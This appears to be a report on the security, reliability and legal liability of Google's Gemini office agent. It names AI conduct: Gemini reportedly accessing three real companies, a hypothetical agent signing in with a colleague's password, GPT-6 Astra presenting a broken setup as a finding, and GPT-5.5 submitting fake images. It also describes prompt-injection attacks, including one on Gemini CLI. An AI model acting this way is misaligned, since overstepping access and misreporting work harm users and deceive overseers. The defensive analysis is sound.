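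### Limiting what the agent can reach

Narrow permissions reduce the damage when an attack gets past the filter. Quinney explains that each Studio flow gets its own credential with only some of its owner's permissions. A flow that sends email can't open Drive or Chat, so an attacker who takes it over can reach only Gmail.

An attacker could still steal a lot, because Gmail alone can provide the whole trifecta. A flow that only sorts incoming mail should therefore not have permission to send mail. Administrators can also stop Gemini from using certain Drive files, such as those labeled "Financial". This protects the launch budget from an injected instruction, but also prevents the agent from including it in Anna's update.

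Permissions work only if the software enforces them correctly. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes an attack on an automated version of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The attack began with text that anyone could post on a public page of GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The agent had a list of permitted tools, but the software didn't enforce it properly, and a file containing credentials had leaked. These faults let the researchers gain editing rights over an entire Google Cloud project.

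Agent Gateway is a second place to enforce limits, at least for MCP traffic. In November, Google Cloud's *Built for trust and control* (2026) announced that MCP servers for Workspace were generally available. Companies should now be able to apply these limits to Gmail and Drive, such as letting an agent read messages but not send them.

### Keeping outside text away from decisions

The simplest way to separate instructions from data is to mark the data. Software can put special characters around an email, or alter its text in a recognisable way, and tell the model not to follow any instructions inside. This requires almost no extra resources. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* reports that clearer boundaries and explicit reminders made attacks succeed less often in tests on tasks such as answering questions about emails. But the model can still fail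 to follow the marks, so the original weakness remains.

A stronger approach makes part of the decision outside the model. The system could make a plan from Anna's request before it opens any email, then refuse every action that isn't in the plan. An injected instruction could still corrupt the wording of the update, but it couldn't add a step that sends the budget to a stranger.

The drawback is that the agent loses much of its ability to revise the plan. In the online shop example, the agent searched Jira for a new opening date only after reading the supplier's email. With a fixed plan, it would have reported the delay without the new date.

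A reasonable compromise is to let outside text prompt the agent to read more company data, but not to send anything or change records. This would allow the Jira search. Web searches should count as sending, because the search terms leave the company. Google's rules about combining tools could support this policy, though Gavish doesn't list which combinations they forbid.

Google's developer platform also has a policy engine based on a design by Eugene Bagdasarian, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, and Lillian Tsai. It checks each action the agent proposes against the user's intent and plain-language rules before the action runs, according to UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. This should work well when Anna asks the agent to change one date and it tries to email the budget. Her intent is harder to judge when she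 asks for "an update for everyone involved", because that might include a supplier.

Researchers are still developing such methods. *ROPE* (2026), for example, bases its rules on where content came from, which software can establish more easily than what the content means.

### Asking a person first

Approval can stop a harmful action that every other defence has missed. In Studio, administrators can require a flow's owner to approve email to people outside the company. They can also set rules that require confirmation only when a flow has used certain data, which reduces interruptions and delays.

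The owner also has to recognise the problem. They can easily refuse an email that sends the budget to an unknown address, but will find it much harder to catch one wrong figure in an email to the right supplier. Quinney gives no data on how often owners notice a bad request.

Some attacks never trigger a request for approval. Suppose a false email says that a supplier has changed banks, and the agent updates the account number in an internal spreadsheet. A rule requiring approval for external email doesn't apply, because nothing has left the company. The finance department then pays the attacker. Companies should require approval for changes to payment details wherever they happen, and the person approving should phone the supplier on a number the company already had.

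### How tests measure the defences

A defence can look better or worse depending on what a test counts. *VeriGrey* (2026) counts an attack goal as achieved once the agent carries it out, however many attempts that takes. An attacker who eventually achieves six of ten goals has a success rate of 60%, even if most attempts failed. This measure suits an office agent because an attacker can send more than one email. *VeriGrey* also measures how often the agent still completes the user's task, because an agent that refused all work would otherwise get a perfect score.

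Many tests record only whether an attack succeeded. An email attack may take several steps, so this result doesn't show how far a failed attack got. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions to find the confidential budget but fails to send it has come much closer to a leak than one that ignored the email.

Most researchers use simulated mailboxes and websites, which are easy to control but may miss failures that happen in real ones. *LivePI* (2026) instead ran OpenClaw, an AI agent, on a virtual machine with working email, chat and web access and a cryptocurrency wallet with limited funds, all under the researchers' control. Test designs also differ, which makes it hard to say which defence is best, so *INFUSE* (2026) compares defences under a single procedure.

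A company in the preview could copy the *LivePI* approach on a small scale by giving a coworker agent a test mailbox and a folder of invented secrets. Its security team would send the agent both normal and malicious messages, then count the leaks and the unfinished tasks. The team should repeat the test whenever Google changes the agent's model.

### When an agent oversteps without an attacker

An agent can also cause harm without being tricked, by pursuing a legitimate task in a way its user never intended. Filters help little in these cases because there is no malicious text to find. Permissions and approval requirements still work because they restrict the agent's actions, whatever the reason for them.

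In September 2026, Google said that Gemini had accessed three real companies during a cybersecurity test. According to *Google Says Gemini Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (Abdullahi, 2026), the incident exposed risks around credentials, test environments and agent containment.

In tests of this kind, testers usually ask a model to look for ways into computer systems. Nobody gives an office agent that task, so the incident is weak evidence of how often one would break into another company's systems while preparing a project update.

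An office agent could still overstep on a smaller scale. Suppose Anna asks the launch agent for the latest spending figures, and the finance database denies it access. The agent finds a colleague's password in an old email and signs in with it. It has completed the task, and the figure may be right, but it has ignored a clear sign that it wasn't supposed to see the data. The company can prevent this by having the database accept the agent only with its own credential, and by keeping passwords out of any mailbox or folder the agent can search.

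## How reliably agents complete office work

An agent can ruin a report just by making a mistake, even if nobody attacks it and it doesn't overstep. Google has not published how often the Gemini agent does this, and the customer figures it offered instead measure other things.

### Google's customer figures

Google reported that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, use Gemini Enterprise. This measures how widely Google has sold the product, though a company with a trial in one department may count as much as one where every employee uses it daily. It doesn't measure how often the agents complete their jobs.

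Nearly 500 customers each processed more than a trillion tokens with Google's models in a year. A trillion tokens is enough for about 2.4 million jobs the size of the invented one in the price comparison, which uses 420,000 tokens. These token counts include failed attempts, and an agent that needs two attempts at every job uses twice as many tokens, so the counts could rise because the agent got worse.

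The report from Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, is more informative because it concerns a particular task, a document review that Bradesco cut from an hour to five minutes. To judge that result, one would also need to know how many mistakes reviewers made before and after, and whether the five minutes include a person's check. If an employee had to redo one review in ten from scratch, the average review would take 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 11 minutes, still a large saving.

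Google also chose which customers to present, and it probably left out those with disappointing results. Most of the use behind these figures must have involved older products, since Google opened the October agent only to selected customers. As of early December, there seem to be no independent tests of the agent and no user reports detailed enough to give a success rate. The best substitutes are tests of the models that the agent uses and some arithmetic about long jobs.

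### How small errors add up

A job of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ* if each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent and nobody corrects them. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would therefore complete about 37% of 100-step jobs (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete 90% of them, it would have to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

An agent completes a job much more often if it checks every step and redoes any step in which it finds an error. If the check catches 80% of errors, about 0.2% of steps stay wrong, and the whole job succeeds about 82% of the time.

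| Check after each step | Steps still wrong | Whole job correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| Catches half of all errors | 0.5% | 61% |
| Catches 80% of all errors | 0.2% | 82% |
| Catches 90% of all errors | 0.1% | 90% |
| Catches 80% of one half of the errors and none of the other half | 0.6% | 55% |

The last row is probably closest to a model checking its own work, since the model may use the same outdated skill or file again.

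The timing of the checks also matters. If the agent checks only at the end and restarts the whole job when it finds a fault, the same 80% check results in 74% of jobs being correct, and the average job takes about 203 steps. If it checks after every step, the average is about 101 steps, not counting the checks.

The 37% figure assumes that errors are independent, which real errors aren't, so it is not a forecast for the Gemini agent. At this error rate, a hundred jobs of 100 steps would contain 100 errors on average. If the errors were independent, 63 jobs would fail, but if each failed job contained five errors, only 20 would. Many errors are also harmless, such as a search term that finds nothing, because the agent can try another.

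### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks its own staff do. In November, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the top two on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

An earlier round of the test had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

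In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about what those models could do. Someone who read only the write-up would have been misled about the models and would not have learned of the basic mistake in the setup.

The test is small, and its tasks come from a single employer with demanding editors. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually complete it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks makes the average lower than it would be across all of Epoch's work. Still, the result gives little reason to trust general capability scores as a guide to office work. Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index in October, so its score doesn't offer much assurance that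 it can do office work reliably.

### Spreadsheets, case files and client projects

Argon has the best published result on a test of spreadsheet questions. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) collects 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, each about a complete spreadsheet file. An AI judge that can open the file grades each answer against an average of about 11 criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets them all. Argon passed 38.3% of attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.1%. With only 70 tasks, Argon's score has a standard error of up to 5.8 points, so its lead is not certain.

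In one task, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had to find qualifying tenancies in a property workbook. It missed three that qualified only because of their break clauses. Those clauses were on a separate sheet, where a filter hid one of them. This kind of error is hard to notice in an office because an incomplete list looks the same as a complete one.

The test's tasks are based on work that AI models had already failed to do, so Argon almost certainly does better than 38% on ordinary spreadsheet questions. Nobody can tell from this test how much better.

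*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tested models on longer assignments, with 50 healthcare tasks that would take a professional about 14 hours on average and 80 finance tasks that would take about 17. Each task has a short request and a folder of files, some of them irrelevant or out of date. In one task, the model is asked whether anything should stop a fund's first reports from going to a new client. The reports value a shareholding, which the request doesn't mention, at about $26 million when it is worth about $260,000, because somebody entered a price in South African cents as if it were in rand.

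An AI judge again applied the criteria, and an attempt had to meet all of them to pass. Opus 5.5 came first, passing 24.7% of healthcare attempts and 23.9% of finance attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is on by default in the Gemini Enterprise app, passed 0.8% and 2.8%. Repeating a job on Flash until it succeeds makes no sense at these rates, however cheap the tokens are.

Under a strict pass rate, attempts that nearly succeeded count as failures. When Finley and colleagues required attempts to meet only 90% of the criteria, Opus 5.5 passed 62.4% of healthcare attempts and 58.3% of finance attempts. But the criteria aren't weighted, so an attempt can meet nearly all of them and miss the decisive one. In the fund task, an agent could identify the incorrect price in its memo and still recommend releasing the reports too early.

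The two finance scores also show that Opus 5.5's errors are concentrated in some attempts. It met every criterion in about 24% of attempts and at least 90% of the criteria in 58%. The median finance task has about 57 criteria. An agent that met each one independently with 97.5% probability would also pass about 24% of attempts, but it would meet at least 90% of the criteria in more than 99%. Some of Opus 5.5's attempts therefore go badly wrong. A quick review should catch many of these, which makes them easier for an employer to manage than small mistakes scattered across all the work.

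Models score much higher on APEX-Agents, a test from Mercor, than on *DAYJOB*. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* describes multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that use real tools in Google's office suite. Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5%, Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% and Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 67.8%, each with a margin of about five points. On *DAYJOB*, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed none of the healthcare attempts and 2.8% of the finance ones. Differences in task length and grading strictness could account for much of this gap. A company can't apply either test's success rates to its own jobs.

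### Tests with human graders

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects from fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human graders compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 produced acceptable work on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent at the test's release in October 2025 managed 2.5%. These scores have limited relevance here because the Claude models are not the versions that Google lists for its app, and much of the work is unlike office work.

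First, the software around the model contributed to the gain. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a second agent played a demanding client, opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent faulty work back. The table above describes this kind of checking and correction, and the Center for AI Safety credits it with turning extra spending into better work. Because the software affects the results, testing a model in other software can understate or overstate how well the Gemini agent would perform with the same model.

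The Center also tried replacing its human graders with AI judges, which ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated GPT-5.5's success almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model. *GDP.xlsx* and *DAYJOB* also depend on AI judges. Their detailed criteria require less subjective judgment than a client's assessment of a building design, so the problem is probably smaller there, but their published scores could still be too high.

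OpenAI's GDPval test also relies on human experts, who compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI has released 220 of them. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) describes a task in which the model has to build a tool for assessing the risk of applicants for a federal grant. The public tasks take an expert a median of 2.34 hours, according to *Joules-to-GDP* (2026).

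A good GDPval result would mainly be evidence that an agent can do well-specified work. GDPval's public requests average 337 words, and three-quarters of the tasks come with at most one file, whereas finance requests in *DAYJOB* average 81 words and come with about 26 files. Finley and colleagues note that GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, did worse on GDPval when the request left out where to find the data and how to approach the problem. Kurian's slogan, "objectives, not instructions", encourages employees to omit these details.

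Another test, GDPx, covers 206 tasks in specialist fields such as chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for two of Google's newer models, Carbon and Neon. The table lists the results for the models most relevant to the agent.

| Test | Gemini models | Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| GDP.xlsx (spreadsheet questions) | 4 Argon 38.3% | Opus 5.5 30.3%, Sonnet 5.5 29.1% |
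| DAYJOB, healthcare | 3.8 Flash 0.8% | Opus 5.5 24.7% |
| DAYJOB, finance | 3.8 Flash 2.8% | Opus 5.5 23.9% |
| APEX-Agents (banking, law, consulting) | 3.7 Flash 67.8% | Sonnet 5.5 75.5%, Opus 5.5 73.5% |
| GDPx (specialist fields) | 4 Carbon 10.9%, 4 Neon 10.1% | Opus 5.5 12% |

Scores in different rows can't be compared, and every score measures a model running in a tester's software. Within a row, though, scores can differ a lot between models, so a company that lets Smart Routing choose between Flash and Opus 5.5 for a long finance job has good reason to check which one it picked.

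### Why a 27-hour time horizon doesn't mean 27 hours of office work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a measure that seems to fit an agent that works for days. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a set of largely software tasks. The model may finish a task much sooner than the 27 hours a person would need.

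Few employers would accept a coin toss on a task worth more than three days of an employee's time. For illustration, suppose a model makes fatal errors at a constant rate, so that it completes half of all 27-hour tasks. It would then complete 90% of four-hour tasks, and 99% of tasks that take a person about 23 minutes. (METR's data need not follow this curve.)

The 27-hour horizon is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that different assumptions hardly changed the speed of improvement but did change the horizons. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27 hours anywhere from about 12 to 62.

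The larger problem is that much office work is harder to check than software. An agent writing code can run the quick, frequent checks that help so much in the error calculation, but there is no such test for a project update. Developers can also automatically reward a model in training for correct code, but not for good judgment. METR included some tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new tests for AI models, and its staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

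Task length may not be the right measure of difficulty outside programming. 新智元 reports that in the Remote Labor Index, tasks that take people longer are not reliably harder for AI, though they tend to be in software. A two-day job of renaming and filing documents could be easier for the Gemini agent than a ten-minute reply to an angry customer. METR's trend is a good reason to expect agents to improve quickly, but a company can't use its time horizon to decide which office jobs to delegate.

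### When a team of agents does worse than one

The Gemini agent can divide a job among sub-agents, and a model that behaves well alone may behave worse in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

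The agents had two goals that they couldn't both meet. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and treating each one cost $4,000. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating 27 of those patients, which cost $108,000, or an average of $1,080 across the test set, before counting the other patients' costs.

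With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. But on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the model does alone or how a team did on another task.

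Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to somebody else. Each programmer had one part to build. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to fix it. Some agents explained the problem away or treated it as another agent's job. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, 84% of the average gap disappeared. The explanation fits the news task less well, because only one of the five models consistently showed the same link there.

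The researchers gave the teams a group chat and had agents review each other's work, in some cases with explicit instructions to look for safety problems, but these remedies did not work reliably. Combining two measures helped most. The manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work, and one agent became the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent, but still left Opus 4.6 eight points behind on the news task.

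The study tested only Claude models, none of which are versions Google now lists, and deliberately used conflicting goals. An ordinary project update has no such conflict, but the same mechanism could easily occur in one. A sub-agent asked to return the shop's budget might notice that nobody has edited Tom's spreadsheet since September, and return the total anyway because the file's age wasn't part of its task.

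Google's design has a main agent that coordinates the others, but that may not be enough, since the teams in the study also had a manager. A company could try instructing the Gemini agent to have one sub-agent compare the finished work with the sources, with permission to correct any part of it. The company would need to test whether the Gemini agent follows this instruction and whether the extra agent improves the result enough to justify the cost.

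### What a fair test would measure

A fair test of the Gemini agent would use the product itself, with its memory, connectors and Smart Routing switched on, and a company's real tasks. The company could draw 200 tasks at random from the past three months, including the easy ones that benchmarks leave out. Employees should submit each request in its original words, because a tester who expands "send me the latest" into a page of instructions has done part of the agent's work.

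The files also have to be as they were on the day of the request, or the agent may find the finished report in Drive and copy it.

The test should let the agent ask questions. *DAYJOB* told its agents not to, which puts them at a disadvantage to an employee who can ask a colleague which price list is current. But the test should count the time people spend answering. It should also run some jobs overnight and interrupt a few, to see whether the agent resumes correctly or sends the same email twice.

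A company evaluating the agent needs results for employees working alone, employees using the agent, and the agent working alone. Employees make mistakes too, so an agent that gets 8% of reports wrong may be an improvement if employees get 10% wrong. GDPWorks, a published set of tasks, could serve as a model. *Joules-to-GDP* describes 83 tasks with work by experts alone, work by experts using AI, and records of how long the work took. Graders who know the subject should judge all the work without being told who or what produced it.

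Graders should separate work that is ready to use, work that needs correction, failures that the agent admits and errors that it presents as correct. An agent that says it couldn't find the current budget delays an employee by a few minutes, but one that takes €80,000 from an old file and presents it as the current budget can do much more harm. A single success rate that treats the two alike would be misleading. They should also list every unrequested action the agent took, such as changing a record or emailing a supplier.

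A measure of the human time a task takes should include writing the request, answering the agent's questions, checking the result and repairing it. Suppose a job takes an employee an hour by hand. With the agent, she spends 5 minutes on the request and 15 on the check, and does the job herself if the agent has failed. At a success rate of *p*, she spends 20 + 60 × (1 − *p*) minutes on average, so the agent saves her time on average if it succeeds on more than a third of such jobs.

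If a job takes 20 minutes by hand, and requesting it from the agent takes 5 minutes and checking the result takes 10, the agent has to succeed more than 75% of the time to save time overall. Short jobs are therefore a poor choice for a first trial unless they are very quick to check, even though agents probably complete a larger share of them than of long jobs. Bradesco's five-minute figure would be much more informative with a similar breakdown.

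The calculation assumes that the employee catches every failure. The company could test this by putting known errors into some of the agent's reports and counting how many she misses. If the agent succeeds in 80% of jobs and she catches 80% of its failures, she misses failures in 4 of every 100 jobs. Her attention may fade after several weeks of mostly correct reports, so the company should repeat this part of the test later.

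If an agent completes 80% of 200 test jobs, the margin of error is about five or six percentage points either way. A test of that size can distinguish a useful agent from a poor one, but it is too small to compare two similar models or to judge a type of job that appears only ten times. Running each job more than once would show whether the agent keeps failing at the same ones.

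## Data protection and legal responsibility

Some of an agent's errors affect people outside the company, who had no say in whether it used one. Suppose a company in Leeds advertises for an accountant, and 80 people apply by email to the personnel department's coworker agent. Maria, a personnel officer, has told the agent to pick the five best candidates and reply to the rest. It ranks the applications and sends 75 rejections. One of them tells David Clarke that he lacks the accounting qualification the job requires. He has the qualification and attached the certificate. In the spring the agent had saved a note about another David Clarke, who applied for a different job without one. (The case is hypothetical.)

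### Who has to answer for the rejection

The employer is legally responsible in nearly every version of this case. Under both the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the version Britain kept after leaving the EU, an organisation's duties depend on its role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data for the controller and on its instructions. The *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, calls controllers the "main decision makers". The employer is the controller here because it decided to hire an accountant, collect applications and let an agent rank them.

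The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* says that organisations that deploy agents may not fully control what the agents do, but they still decide whether to deploy them and how much risk to accept. This general point answers an objection the company might make, that the ranking criteria were chosen by the agent, using a model that Smart Routing may have picked. The ICO adds that agents "are not and should not be considered as legal entities". These are the ICO's early views and not formal guidance, but the regulator seems unlikely to abandon them, because a company could then escape its duties by giving vaguer instructions.

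Google is most likely a processor here. It has to keep the applications secure, follow the company's instructions and help the company respond to applicants' requests. It can owe David compensation if it breaks its own duties as a processor, for example by exposing his application to another customer. It would become a controller if it used the applications for its own purposes, such as training its models. If Google and the company decided the purposes and means together, they would be what the ICO calls joint controllers and would have to set out who is responsible for what.

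If the agent used a Gemini model, Google is also the model supplier. If it used Claude, Anthropic's role depends on whether Anthropic receives the applications, which is unclear from the product's release notes. If Anthropic handles them for Google, it is a sub-processor, and Google is responsible to the company for Anthropic's work. If Google runs Claude without sending Anthropic any data, Anthropic has no role in handling David's data.

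Maria was doing her job when she typed the goal, so she doesn't become a controller, and the company answers to David for her instruction. The company can still discipline her if she ignored its rules. That changes if she acts for herself. If she asked the agent for a neighbour's application out of curiosity, she could be personally liable and might commit a criminal offence.

### One purpose and no more data than it needs

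The company has to tell applicants what it will use their data for. "To choose an accountant" is a clear purpose, but "to support personnel work" is probably too broad, since the ICO warns against purposes that could cover everything an agent might do. The note that misled the agent is an example of the risk, because the company collected the other David Clarke's details for a different job and the agent reused them in a decision that had nothing to do with him.

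The company may also use only the data it needs for that purpose. To rank the applications, the agent needs the job description and the applications, but not staff appraisals, old applicants' files or a web search on each candidate. According to the ICO, an organisation shouldn't give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later.

This is hard to reconcile with an agent that, as Google describes it, learns continuously from its work. Some of the people the ICO consulted wanted users to choose in advance what an agent can open, while others argued that agents work better with wider context. Narrow access seems clearly right for recruitment. An application should already contain what the employer needs to judge it, so limiting access should do little to reduce the agent's usefulness. If the company had deleted the agent's notes on unsuccessful applicants once the company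 no longer needed them, David might have reached the shortlist.

If a company plans to use personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, it must assess that risk first. Ranking job applicants with an agent very probably requires this assessment.

### When David asks what the agent remembers

David can ask the company for a copy of the personal data it holds about him, and it normally has a month to reply. The company has to search the agent's mailbox and Drive, the ranking, and the agent's memory, whichever kind the software used. A conclusion the agent drew about him, such as "weak on tax", is also personal data.

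The memory search could easily go wrong. If the agent filed the note under the name alone, the company might send David the other man's details and commit a second breach while investigating the first. If it searches by email address, it may miss the note that caused the rejection.

David can also have false information about him corrected. The ICO warns that inaccurate information in an agent's memory can affect many later decisions, and that correcting it may require anything from resetting a preference to a more fundamental fix to the model. In his case, the company would have to separate the two men's information in the agent's memory, correct the ranking and look for other decisions that used the note.

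David's right to deletion is more limited. The company may keep records that it needs to defend a legal claim, so it could refuse to delete the rejection while he is disputing it. The company should still stop the agent from using the disputed note.

Some of what the agent learned may remain after any deletion. Suppose it inferred from several applications that candidates from small firms rarely suit the company. A search for David won't find that rule because it contains no names, but the rule could keep lowering the ranking of people like him. An employer that can't view and delete the agent's individual memories should keep applications out of the agent's long-term memory.

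### Rejecting people without a person

British rules on automated decisions changed on 5 February 2026. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, the old Article 22 of the UK GDPR prohibited such decisions with narrow exceptions, but an employer may now make them if it provides safeguards. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The safeguards apply if the decision also has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, which a job rejection can have.

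The company must tell David about the decision, let him give his side, give him a way to get a person involved and let him contest the result. Article 22C of the UK GDPR puts this duty on the controller, here the company, for any decision taken "by or on behalf of" it. The company therefore can't pass the duty to Google, even though Google's software made the choice.

Even if the agent had shown Maria the 75 rejections before sending them and she had clicked "Approve all", the decisions would still have been solely automated. In an example from the ICO, software sorts candidates into colours and a manager approves the rejection of the "red" ones without properly considering them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated. An approval step can stop an agent from sending a bad email to a supplier, but in recruitment it satisfies the law only if the person approving properly considers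 each applicant.

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, based on evidence from more than 30 employers, concludes that many are likely making solely automated decisions without enough safeguards. These employers volunteered to talk to the regulator, so the problem may well be worse among those that didn't.

DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, explains that the ICO lets employers either accept that a decision is automated and provide the safeguards, or involve a person meaningfully. If Maria spends five minutes on each of the 75 rejections, she needs six and a quarter hours. If the company relies on the safeguards instead, and eight rejected applicants ask for a 15-minute review, she needs two hours. But reviews on request find only the errors that applicants notice. David noticed his because the email gave a false reason. If it had said only that other candidates were stronger, he would probably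 have believed it. Spending about six hours checking the rejections seems reasonable for 80 applications.

An applicant's health can change which rules apply. If another candidate mentions an illness to explain a career gap, she has disclosed "special category data", which is sensitive information such as health, religion and ethnic origin. DLA Piper notes that the older, stricter rules still apply to automated decisions that use such data. A person should decide these cases, including those where the agent may have inferred an illness that nobody mentioned.

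Ministers could change the law in Britain again without a new Act, because Article 22D of *Rights of the data subject* lets them specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

The same company would have less freedom in Dublin. Under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, people have a right not to be subject to significant decisions that software makes alone. The exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or based on explicit consent. The company could argue that it needed the ranking to hire somebody, but that argument is weak when one employee could read all the applications in a day or two. As of spring 2026, the EU had not loosened its limits on automated recruitment, according to a comparison on the legal news site Mondaq. In Dublin, Maria should therefore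 make the decisions herself.

### What Britain's regulator is asking

On 8 October, the day Google announced the agent, the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents, with responses due by 20 November. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026). He was commenting on reports that agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems. The ICO had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about such cases. DIGIT doesn't list Google among them, though Google is one of ten developers that have made or promised changes to how their models handle personal data.

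The document covers security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose, and lawful processing. It isn't binding, but the responses will inform a statutory code, which the ICO considers when enforcing the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counts 30 requests for evidence, of which eight concern transparency. Several bear directly on David's rejection:

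- What should developers tell the organisations that use their agents, so that everyone can work out who is a controller and who is a processor?
- How can logs support lawful decisions that an agent makes in several stages?
- How can an organisation show afterwards what an agent did and with whose data?

The first question suggests that the ICO is sure somebody is responsible but less sure how companies in a supply chain should divide the work. The ICO also asks whether uncertainty about the law has delayed or stopped the use of agents.

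The ICO does not appear to have published any results by early December. The closest thing is its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), which came out a week before the deadline. The report states that an organisation can't transfer its responsibility by having an agent run a campaign. The ICO also expects organisations to get evidence of how a supplier's system works, and not to rely on contractual assurances alone. This reasoning isn't specific to advertising, so an employer should expect the same treatment.

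### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk. Its list includes AI systems intended for recruitment, in particular for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The list would cover an agent that ranks job applicants in Dublin, even if the same agent's other work, such as writing project updates, isn't on it.

An exception covers narrow or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk. Sorting emails by vacancy would probably qualify, but ranking the applicants wouldn't, because the exception never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's performance at work.

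The employer's duties would include human supervision, keeping logs and telling applicants about the system. The employer could also take on the much heavier duties of a "provider", the Act's term for the company that develops a system or puts it on the market. This can happen when a customer changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk. If Google sells the agent for general office work and the employer uses it for recruitment, the employer may have to produce the technical documentation and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, both of which would be difficult without Google's help.

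None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions already apply, so the company can't use the delay as a reason to let the agent reject people on its own.

### Whether an agent's message binds the company

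A rejection doesn't create a contract. But suppose the agent had made the opposite mistake and offered David the job at £52,000, and he had accepted and resigned from his old one.

The company would probably be bound by the offer. English courts generally judge an offer by how a reasonable person would understand it, and this offer was emailed from a mailbox the company had set up to deal with applicants. An AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense, because it isn't a legal person. A court would more likely treat the email as the company's own.

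The best-known decision on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded him about C$650 in damages. The award was for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on, so the case doesn't settle whether software can make a contract.

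*Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, comes closer. Software had traded cryptocurrency without human involvement, and a fault let some trades go through at about 250 times the market price. The majority held that the trades were binding. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. This test is harder to apply to a language model, because its developers don't write rules for particular offers.

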